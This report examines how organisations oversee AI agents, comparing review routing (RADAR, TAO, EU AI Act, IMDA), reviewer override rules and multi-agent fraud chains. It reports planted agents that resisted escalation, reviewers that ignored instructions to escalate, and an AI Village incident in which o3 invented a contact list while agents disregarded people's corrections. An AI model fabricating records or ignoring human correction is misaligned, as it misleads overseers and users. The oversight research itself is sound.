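The language model reads the change itself and sorts each part into a safe category, such as a new comment or test, or a risky one, such as a possible security flaw. It can approve only if every part is safe and its stated confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR also excludes some code whatever its score, including code covered by US rules on financial reporting. A change that fails any gate goes to a person. When an AI agent's change passes every gate, RADAR still waits for a set period in which a person can reject it.

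A person may add a change they wrote to the codebase immediately if it meets the first set of requirements, and someone reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets a stricter set, nobody has to review it.

Meta's divisions can choose different thresholds. One division relaxed the threshold for AI agents so much that the risk score effectively stopped filtering their changes, and the division relied on the language model instead. Anyone assessing RADAR would need to know each division's settings as well as the general design.

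A percentile also differs from the approval threshold in the previous section, which is a probability. If Meta recalculates the percentiles as new changes arrive, a P50 cutoff always allows about half of them, even in a month when all the changes are riskier than usual. The retailer would do better to convert each risk score to a probability and compare it with the 5% threshold for merges.

### What RADAR's incident rate measures

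By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 to the codebase. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them at one-third the rate. Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so the lower rates don't show that RADAR reviews code much better than people do.

Adams and colleagues give an example that allows a rough estimate of the selection effect. If Meta flags the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores, that group includes 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (0.6 / 0.1), and the rest at 0.44 times the average (0.4 / 0.9). Even if both groups receive identical review, the unflagged changes therefore cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate.

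RADAR selects more narrowly than that. Suppose it handled exactly the safest half of all changes, and that half contained 2% of the changes that cause incidents. Its incident rate would be 0.02 / 0.98 of the rate in the other half, or about one forty-ninth. The risk score could account for the entire reported difference. Adams and colleagues don't report the share of incidents in the safest half, so we can't tell from the comparison whether RADAR's review is better or worse than a person's. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

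The paper calculates both rates from the changes RADAR reviewed, but only 62% of those entered the codebase through RADAR. If the other 38% never entered the codebase, the incident rate per added change would be about 1/31 of the comparison rate. Some of them probably did enter after a person reviewed them, so the correct figure is unclear.

According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. This is more direct evidence about what would have happened without RADAR, but the experts had to guess what a reviewer would have noticed.

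Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse, but they give incident and reversal rates only for the whole rollout, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the threshold changed. Other rules may have changed at the same time.

The claims about speed have similar problems. RADAR's changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review, but they were also simpler than the changes people reviewed. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to finish a change. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that the changes people reviewed took over 330% longer.

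Meta could settle the main question by randomly assigning half of the eligible changes to RADAR and half to human reviewers. Incidents are rare, so the experiment would have to include many changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

A firm can still justify using RADAR without proving that it is better than a person. By the formula in the previous section, a person's review is worth its cost only if enough of the changes are bad. If the risk score identifies a group with almost no bad changes, the firm can skip human review for that group, even if a person would have caught slightly more. The decision depends on the actual number of incidents per thousand changes in that group and the cost of those incidents, neither of which Adams and colleagues publish.

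### Letting the agents decide when to escalate

In a hospital, a nurse may handle a simple case and call a physician or specialist for a harder one. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) imitates this arrangement with language models. Its system, TAO, uses up to three tiers of agents to judge the safety of medical cases and requests.

A recruiting agent reads the case and picks the kinds of expertise the case needs. A routing agent then assigns each recruited agent to a tier and sends the case to the lowest tier that has an agent. Each agent there returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. The agents in a tier can discuss the case and reach a joint decision.

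One agent's vote to escalate is enough to refer the case to the next tier. In some configurations, agents in the higher tier can reject the referral and return the case with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment. The system may also ask a human clinician to step in.

Kim and colleagues found that agents often requested human review even when they were highly confident. When an agent was more than 90% confident and still asked for a person, it had usually rated the risk as high or critical. An agent can be certain that a drug combination is dangerous and still be right to ask a doctor. TAO's separate ratings for risk and confidence are useful because a system that escalated only on low confidence would miss such cases.

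Kim and colleagues report that TAO did best on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, beating the next-best method by up to 8.2%. The table shows results on four benchmarks using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | TAO | Next best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to difficult medical prompts | 64.6 ± 3.8 | 60.6 | 4.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0 ± 2.1 | 91.3 | 0.7 |
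| Choices in medical triage | 62.0 ± 2.2 | 57.1 | 4.9 |
| Resistance to attacks using images | 90.3 ± 1.2 | 89.2 | 1.1 |

Only the triage gain is much larger than the variation in TAO's own results. The triage benchmark also measures something narrower than its name suggests. It checks whether a model chooses the option that fits a stated ethical preference, such as fairness or avoiding risk, and no patients are involved. (A fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, is missing from the table because the paper describes lower scores on it as safer but marks TAO's score, the highest, as the best.)

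Kim and colleagues tested whether the gains came from using several agents or from the tiers themselves. The full TAO system scored over 3.2% higher than a version with all the agents in one tier. It had a smaller advantage over a single agent playing all the roles.

The first tier seems to matter most. Safety fell furthest when Kim and colleagues removed the first-tier agents, but that tier had three agents and the top tier had only one. In a second, more convincing experiment, TAO did almost as well with the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above as it did with the strongest models everywhere. The reverse order did worse. An organisation that uses its cheapest model for initial screening and saves its best model for escalated cases could therefore be making a mistake, because a danger the screening model misses may never reach the better one.

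Kim and colleagues also planted agents that rated risks as low and resisted escalation. Safety declined as they added more of these agents, though TAO remained safer than two other multi-agent systems. They acknowledge that models built on the same foundation could make this kind of error together without any malicious instruction.

In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised TAO's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%. This supports involving an expert, but a system that is still wrong in 40% of cases is not ready to direct patient care. The benchmark scores also measure only the final answers. To judge how well TAO sorts cases into tiers, a hospital would need to know how many dangerous cases stayed in the lowest tier and how many harmless ones reached a doctor.

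### Sorting by legal category

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines largely by their use. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires human oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

Under the law, a system's category determines whether Article 14 applies. If it does, the provider has to decide how much oversight is proportionate, and may build it into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The article does not set a scale of risk or a number of reviews.

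It does require that the people responsible for oversight be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The article's most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a wrong identification in these areas could have very serious consequences for the person concerned.

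Requiring two people to confirm a match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each checker accepts 10% of wrong matches and rejects 5% of correct ones, and that their errors are independent. Together, they accept only 1% of wrong matches (0.1 × 0.1) but reject 9.75% of correct ones (1 − 0.95²). The protection against wrong matches is weaker if the second checker sees the first one's decision and tends to agree with it. The law's requirement that they check "separately" is therefore important, but it doesn't help when both are looking at the same misleading photograph.

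None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2, 2028.

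There is therefore no record of how well Article 14 works, and it will be hard to produce one. The law requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but doesn't say what share of errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment could show whether someone would press a stop button in time, since a checklist could confirm only that the button exists.

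Legal categories can be a poor guide to a firm's own losses. The retailer's payments agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, although one mistake could cost $49,500. An agent that ranked job applicants probably would, even if a bad ranking cost the retailer nothing, because it could unfairly deny someone a job. The law makes it harder for a firm to ignore that harm by considering only its own losses.

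### Official guidance on approvals

Singapore has published guidance on agents in particular. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, describes four levels of human involvement:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment.
3. A person approves only critical steps or handles failures, for example when a payment exceeds a set amount.
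4. A person observes and may audit the work afterwards.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work. Users may set stricter limits, such as requiring their approval for purchases above a chosen price. If no reviewer is available, IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action by default.

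The form of approval can also vary. A person might accept or reject a request to read a database, but edit a complex plan before the agent starts. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for the decision. IMDA advises keeping requests short and explaining the risk, since a reviewer may not understand a long technical log.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, is an example of graded approval. It may read files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. This is surprising because a command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands and asking again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. It also suggests stricter settings for projects with access to passwords, sensitive data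 or live systems than for internal documentation.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions are bad. In the retailer's example, one payment in a hundred is bad, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of payments, while one who never read them would approve 100%. With four payments a day, it could take months to tell the two apart. The retailer could find out sooner by adding a few fake invoices and checking whether the reviewer stops them.

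### Choosing a sorting rule

Each way of sorting needs different information and misses different problems.

| Sorting rule | Example | What the organisation needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Codex Auto-review | A boundary that programs can enforce | Harm inside the boundary |
| Predicted risk | RADAR | Many past cases with known results | New kinds of failure, and rare but very costly ones |
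| Agents' judgement | TAO | Agents that recognise danger | Errors that the agents make confidently |
| Legal category | EU AI Act | A clear description of the system's use | Large losses outside the listed uses |
| Kind of action | Singapore's guidance | A list of actions with serious consequences | Harmless-looking actions that lead to serious ones |

If the retailer reviewed only actions that took effect outside the company, it would review refunds and payments but no notes. The research agent's note with a fraudulent bank account number, described earlier, would not be reviewed. The retailer would also need to check any attempt to copy an account number into the supplier file.

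Scaling review to predicted risk suits the coding agent best. It makes 50 merges a day, or about 18,000 a year, and about 180 of those are bad, so the retailer could begin to learn what bad merges have in common. The payments agent makes only about 1,460 payments a year, of which about 15 are bad. A model trained on so few examples would be a weak basis for skipping payment reviews that are worth hundreds of dollars each.

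The simplest rule for payments is that a person reviews all of them, however confident the payments agent is, since a forged invoice is designed to make it confident. An agent's doubts can still be a reason to add review. If the support agent is unsure about a refund that a model would normally check, it should be able to send the refund to a person, but its confidence should not let it skip the model's check.

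These rules work better together. RADAR first excludes sensitive code, then applies the risk score, then runs a language model check, and a change that fails at any stage goes to a person. The retailer could handle merges the same way, always sending code that handles payments or the checkout page to a person and using the risk score to decide which other changes need human review. More checks mean more false blocks, but here a false block only adds a human review, which is far less harmful than a bad merge.

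The retailer also needs to check the actions that its rules exempt from review, or it will learn about mistakes there only when they cause visible harm. A person could carefully examine a random sample. If 300 sampled merges all turn out to be good, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the merges that skip human review are bad. At $5 each, these checks would cost $1,500, less than the loss from one bad merge. The retailer should sample each kind of action separately, because 300 actions drawn from all its agents' work would include about 239 research notes and only 12 merges.

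## When a reviewer may overrule an agent

Once the retailer has decided which actions get reviewed, it needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the agent. The right rule depends on how good the reviewer is and what it would have the power to do when it is wrong.

### Competence and power

A reviewer's competence is its ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Its power is what it may do about them: advise, block, replace or escalate.

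The retailer's model reviewer catches 80% of bad payments and objects to 1% of good ones. If it can only block payments, its review is worth $391 per payment by the earlier formula. Suppose the retailer instead lets it replace any payment it objects to, and that it always corrects a bad payment but always turns a good one into a bad one. Each correction is then worth $50,000, because the retailer gains $500 instead of losing $49,500, and each spoiled payment costs $50,000. With the same accuracy as before, the reviewer corrects 0.8% of all payments and spoils 0.99%, so its review now loses the retailer about $95 per payment.

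### One review, two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested two rules for when a reviewer may overrule an agent. A reviewing model read a proposed decision and wrote a response, and Ali worked out the final decision under each rule. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation became final whenever its response was in the required format. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation could replace the proposal only if the response correctly recorded that the proposal broke a binding limit and that the recommendation did not. A program checked this record against the task's data.

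Each task offered seven options. The first duty was to respect a limit, and the second was to choose the best option that did so. In 96 spatial-policy tasks, seven imaginary groups each preferred one point in a space of possible policies. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected group's point, and the best policy had the smallest total weighted distance from all seven groups' points. In 96 portfolio tasks, the chosen set of public projects had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best set gave the greatest public benefit.

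The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two small models that anyone can download and run (open-weight models). Each reviewer saw every task three times, once with a correct proposal, once with one that violated the limit, and once with one that complied but was not the best.

Under broad override, each model overruled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals with worse recommendations. The gate left all of them unchanged. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the gate and broad override in the share of final decisions that were best.

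| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violations | Compliant but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial policy | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial policy | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The signs in the first and last columns follow from the rules, because a gate that acts only on violations can neither spoil a correct proposal nor improve a compliant one, so the finding is the size of the effects. Mistral was good at improving compliant portfolios, so the gate blocked many improvements there. On spatial tasks, neither model improved many compliant proposals, so the gate blocked few improvements. The gate also increased the share of decisions that respected the limits, by 28.5 points for Qwen on portfolios and by 1.0 to 7.6 points in the other three tests.

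The program behind the gate could have detected these violations without a reviewer. The reviewer contributed by proposing a replacement. At a real company, a reviewer could also find evidence that is hard to locate but easy to check. For example, it might search a long supplier contract for the clause that caps a price, and a program could then confirm that the invoice exceeds the cap.

### Retain, replace or escalate

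The first version of the experiment always asked the reviewer for a recommendation. The reviewer could recommend the original proposal, but the format may have encouraged it to change something. Ali therefore ran a second version, on 48 of the spatial tasks, that required the reviewer to choose explicitly between retaining the proposal, replacing it and escalating. The two models reacted in opposite ways. The table shows the results when every replacement took effect.

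| Outcome | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violations made compliant | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Compliant proposals improved to the best option | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Compliant proposals turned into violations | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Escalations in all 144 reviews | 0 | 0 |

Qwen became so cautious that it left 19 violations in place. Mistral replaced every correct proposal, and three of those replacements broke the limit. The evidence gate did not change Qwen's results. For Mistral, it kept all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also prevented the 30 improvements.

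A firm therefore can't assume that a "leave it alone" option will restrain a reviewer. It should test each reviewing model with the exact form it will use, and retest when either changes. Asking for more detail doesn't reliably help. When Ali required the reviewer to write down one more figure about its recommended option, Qwen found the best option less often, while Mistral found it more often but also broke the limit more often.

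Neither model ever escalated, though their instructions required it if they could not verify the comparison. The retailer shouldn't leave escalation entirely to a reviewer's discretion. A program could escalate automatically whenever the reviewer objects to an action that breaks no checkable limit.

### How often each case occurs

Whether the gate is better overall depends on how often the agent's proposals are correct, in violation, or compliant but not the best. If π is the share of proposals of each kind and δ is the gate's effect on that kind, the overall effect is

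Δ = π(correct)·δ(correct) + π(violating)·δ(violating) + π(suboptimal)·δ(suboptimal).

For Qwen on portfolios, the gate's effect is +59.4 points when a proposal is correct, −2.1 when it violates a limit and −51.0 when it is suboptimal. If 80% of proposals are correct, 10% violate a limit and 10% are suboptimal, the net effect is a gain of about 42 points (47.5 − 0.2 − 5.1). If the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%, it is a loss of about 24 points (11.9 − 0.2 − 35.7). Among proposals that respect the limits, the gate is better for Qwen if more than 46% are correct, and for Mistral if more than 68% are.

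Ali also had the models make their own proposals for the spatial tasks. Eight of Qwen's proposals were correct, 14 were violations and 74 were suboptimal. Broad override by a second Qwen corrected two wrong decisions and spoiled seven of the eight correct ones, so the retailer would have been better off without such a reviewer. With the gate, the review corrected one decision and spoiled none. Mistral made four correct proposals. Broad override corrected six of its decisions and spoiled four, while review with the gate corrected none and spoiled none.

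The formula counts every suboptimal decision as an equal failure. Paying a fraudster is far worse for the retailer than sending a payment a day later than ideal, so the retailer should multiply each effect by the money at stake. When violations are expensive, this usually favours the gate.

The percentages deserve little weight outside the experiment. Ali worked alone, used compressed versions of two small models, and had the same model propose and review. The reviewers chose from short tables with known answers, whereas a manager deciding on a refund may have no agreed best answer. A gate also enforces its limit as written, even if the designer left something out.

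### Repairs and damage

Similar results appear with stronger models and other kinds of power. A simpler version of the formula needs only two kinds of attempt, those that would fail without review and those that would succeed. Let p be the share that would fail, r the share of failures that review repairs, and s the share of successes that it spoils. Review then changes the success rate by p·r − (1 − p)·s, which is positive when

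p > s / (r + s).

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derived this rule in *The Intervention Paradox* and tested it with a critic, a small model that watched agents work and predicted whether they would fail. Given one failed run and one successful run, the critic rated the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On a set of questions that required several pieces of information, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 38% or lower. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most about four points.

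Nearly all the damage on those questions came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it. Interrupting another agent just as often, but at random, did about as much harm as following the critic. Even a perfect critic would have added only 4 to 8 points.

The critic did help with simulated household tasks, where agents usually failed. A pilot of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B suggested that interruptions fixed 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded. Interrupting would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed about 89% of the time. In the full test, the best of four methods raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, which is close to the smallest gain the experiment could detect. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before a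 firm lets a critic interrupt its agents.

The same rule explains the results of an experiment in which reviewers could replace an agent's work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 problems and reviewed each other's drafts and their own. The reviewer always wrote the final version and couldn't run the code. The last two columns of the table apply the rule to the paper's counts.

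| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Failure rate at which review breaks even | Writer's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 10% | 28% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 9% | 9% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 29% | 9% |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, helpful reviews made small repairs, while harmful ones often threw away a working program. Xiang and colleagues propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, though Mistral's behaviour in Ali's experiment suggests this may not be enough. The study covers one pair of models and short, self-contained programs, and the reviewers might have done better if they could have run tests.

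### What the reviewer can see

A competent reviewer may still fail if it can't see the relevant evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that most earlier code reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

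OpenAI's code reviewer only advises. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, since an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. OpenAI accepted missing some problems to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

A reviewer that can run the code may still judge it badly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked each of ten recent models to judge 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same model. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, yet they were right only 53% of the time on average. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the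 correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether the code was correct.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted about 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code. Its approval multiplies the odds that code is good by only about 1.2, compared with 4.95 for the retailer's hypothetical model reviewer. The test was hard because it used mistakes that the writing agent had already missed. Models wrote the specifications and no person had checked them, so some may have left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced.

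The reviewers lacked independent evidence of what the code was supposed to do. Cuadron and Gupta also tested giving agents such evidence from outside. They gave agents projects of 20 successive requests and used hidden tests to check the work after each one. When agents were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, the share of completed projects rose from 51% to 59% on average. For two models, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

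The retailer may therefore gain more by giving a reviewer a new source of evidence than by having it reread the agent's work. For a merge, this could be a test written by the person who asked for the change. For a payment, it could be a call to the supplier at a phone number the retailer already had.

### Access that concentrates risk

Giving a reviewer access to everything is the easiest way to ensure that it has the evidence it needs, but a single faulty or compromised reviewer could then do more harm than any agent it supervises. For example, Chen and colleagues found that one of Codex's reviewing models could produce 134 outcomes by itself.

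Least privilege applies to reviewers too. A payments reviewer needs to read the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's bank details, but it doesn't need to edit the supplier file or hold payment credentials.

The power to replace a proposal is a form of access. If the payments reviewer may change the recipient of any payment, it can wait for an ordinary payment and redirect the money. Authority Separation would still count two participants, but the reviewer alone would choose where the money went. A replacement payment should therefore go back for approval as a new proposal, and the reviewer who wrote it should not approve it.

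### Shared blind spots

A reviewer with the right evidence and limited powers may still make the same mistake as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

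Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. But mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As firms adopt better models, their agents and reviewers may become more likely to miss the same problems.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research put the correlation between human forecasters at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

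Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The retailer could make the same mistake by adding more reviewers for payments. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad payments and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad payments get past all three. But suppose 15% of bad payments involve forgeries that none of the three can recognise, and each reviewer independently misses another 5%. Each still misses 20%, but about 15% now get past all three, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not bring that below 15%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops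 a general model of this limit. It also warns that a reviewer may be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those typical of the agent it reviews. The retailer should therefore test the payments reviewer on the payments agent's real mistakes as well as on planted fake invoices.

### Choosing a different reviewer

If similar models miss similar errors, a reviewer from a different family (a set of related models, usually from one developer) should help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a reviewer as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If 70% of an agent's answers are correct and 85% of those its reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was largest when the reviewer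 came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the agent's.

Some strong models gained almost nothing from checking their own work because they already checked it while solving the problem. The type of problem also mattered. A sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, but checking a fact generally requires knowing it. For example, using a different model to review a supplier's account number helps little if that model has never seen the real one.

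Evidence from recent commercial models is mixed. The three OpenAI models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also much more likely to reject correct code when another model had written it. Much of the difference was therefore general leniency towards their own code, whether right or wrong.

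In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude. Song is the study's only author, and the records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output.

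A different model can also inherit the agent's misunderstanding by reading its explanation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads a request, and a second agent reads the first one's code or reasoning before writing tests, the tests may confirm the misreading. The retailer should therefore give the reviewer the original request and source records, and have it reach a first judgement before it reads the agent's explanation.

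### Which powers suit which duties

Ali recommends evidence gates for duties that an agent can show it has met with a short record, such as keeping to a budget, staying within its authority and naming a source. Broad override makes more sense where the goal is a matter of judgement, the agent is rarely right and the reviewer has been shown to improve its work. The retailer's agents are right 99% of the time, so broad override suits them poorly.

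| Power | Suitable use | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The action breaks a limit that a program or document can confirm | The account number on an invoice differs from the one on file |
| Advise | The question is a matter of judgement and a mistake is cheap to undo | A merge works, but the reviewer thinks the code is hard to maintain |
| Escalate | The question is a matter of judgement and a mistake is costly | An invoice has the right details but an unusually high price |
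| Replace | A rule determines the correct replacement and a program can check it | The agent proposes an $80 refund for an item that cost $30 |

A block is most useful when the reviewer returns the action with a specific reason, as Codex's Auto-review does, so that the agent can correct the action. A mistaken block may then do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct code at random, the agents' unnecessary repairs left it correct about 98% of the time. But rejecting half of all correct work cancelled most of the benefit of the checks.

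An unusually large invoice should go to the finance manager, along with the agent's reasoning, the reviewer's objection and the documents supporting each. The retailer should hold the payment until the manager decides, since a day's delay usually costs much less than the $49,500 at risk.

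## Decisions spread across several agents

When several agents each take one step towards a result, every step can pass its own review even when the retailer should have stopped the result. This can happen without anyone being overruled, because no reviewer sees anything to object to.

### A fraud in three approved steps

Suppose the retailer's support agent keeps suppliers' records up to date, and the retailer adds a matching agent that compares each invoice with the supplier's record and the purchase order. A fraudster breaks into a kettle supplier's email account and uses it to tell the retailer that the supplier has changed banks.

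1. The support agent enters the new account number in the supplier's record. Its reviewer confirms that the agent may edit records and that the email came from the address on file.
2. A week later, the fraudster sends an invoice for kettles that the supplier really did deliver. The matching agent finds that the goods and price agree with the purchase order and that the account number agrees with the record. Its reviewer repeats the comparison and gets the same result.
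3. The payments agent sends the money. Its reviewer confirms that the invoice has a match and that the amount is within the limit.

All three reviewers did their jobs correctly, but none was required to check whether the money would reach the supplier. Each agent after the first relied on the previous agent's work, so separation of duty protected the payment less than the involvement of three agents suggests.

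The matching step does extra damage because it looks like independent confirmation. Suppose 5% of payments to recently changed accounts are fraudulent, so the odds that a payment is genuine are 19 to 1. If the record and the invoice had separate sources, a match might be 50 times as likely for a genuine invoice as for a forged one. A match would then raise the odds to 950 to 1, a fraud risk of about 0.1%. But the fraudster supplied both account numbers, so a forged invoice matches as reliably as a genuine one. The risk therefore stays at 5%, which is five times the retailer's threshold for payments and means an average loss of $2,000 on each payment.

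Steps can also combine badly even when every fact is true. If a person must review any payment of $10,000 or more, an agent could send a supplier five payments of $9,900. Each payment is within the rules, but together they move $49,500 without human review.

### What a reviewer of the whole chain needs to see

A reviewer would need the following evidence to catch the kettle fraud:

| Evidence | What it would reveal |
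|---|---|
| The purpose of the chain | The retailer wants to pay the kettle supplier, so the account must belong to that supplier |
| The origin of each important fact | Both copies of the account number came from the same mailbox |
| The history of the record | The account number changed a week before the invoice arrived |
| Related actions | Whether other payments went to the same account or supplier |
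| Checks that nobody made | No one phoned the supplier |

Reid and colleagues describe a "task verification gap", in which agents check their own pieces of work but none compares the final result with the original task. They recommend adding a step to make that comparison. They cite a study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The retailer therefore shouldn't count on the payments agent to notice the support agent's mistake.

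The value of this extra check depends on how many bad payments result from steps that each look acceptable. If half do, reviewers who check steps separately can catch at most 50% of bad payments. A reviewer who sees the whole chain and catches 80% would save the retailer a further $148.50 per payment on average (0.01 × 0.3 × $49,500).

Someone also has to be responsible for the combined result. Reid and colleagues note that investigators may fail to find the cause of a loss because the records are incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify. Sometimes no decisive step exists because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, and better logs won't help. The retailer should decide in advance who is accountable, for example by making the finance manager responsible for whether the right supplier gets paid, whichever agents were involved.

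### Structured handoffs

Agents often pass work to each other in ordinary prose, which makes it easy to leave something out. Under a structured handoff, the sending agent must fill in a fixed set of fields, and a program can check that none is missing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence that doesn't mention the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured handoff, the booking agent would have seen the empty fields and asked about them.

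A program could then enforce the earlier rule that each claim keeps its source attached. If the retailer also required the name of the person who confirmed an account number with the supplier, that field would be empty in the kettle fraud, and the program could block the payment without having to detect fraud.

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical controls, and cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems. But a program can only check that a field has an entry of the right form. If an agent writes "confirmed" because it read that in the email, the handoff will be complete but the entry will be wrong. The system that records the phone call should fill in that field, and the agents should not be able to edit it.

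The same danger exists with shared files. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label recording who created the file, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a real record.

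### Two halves of an access code

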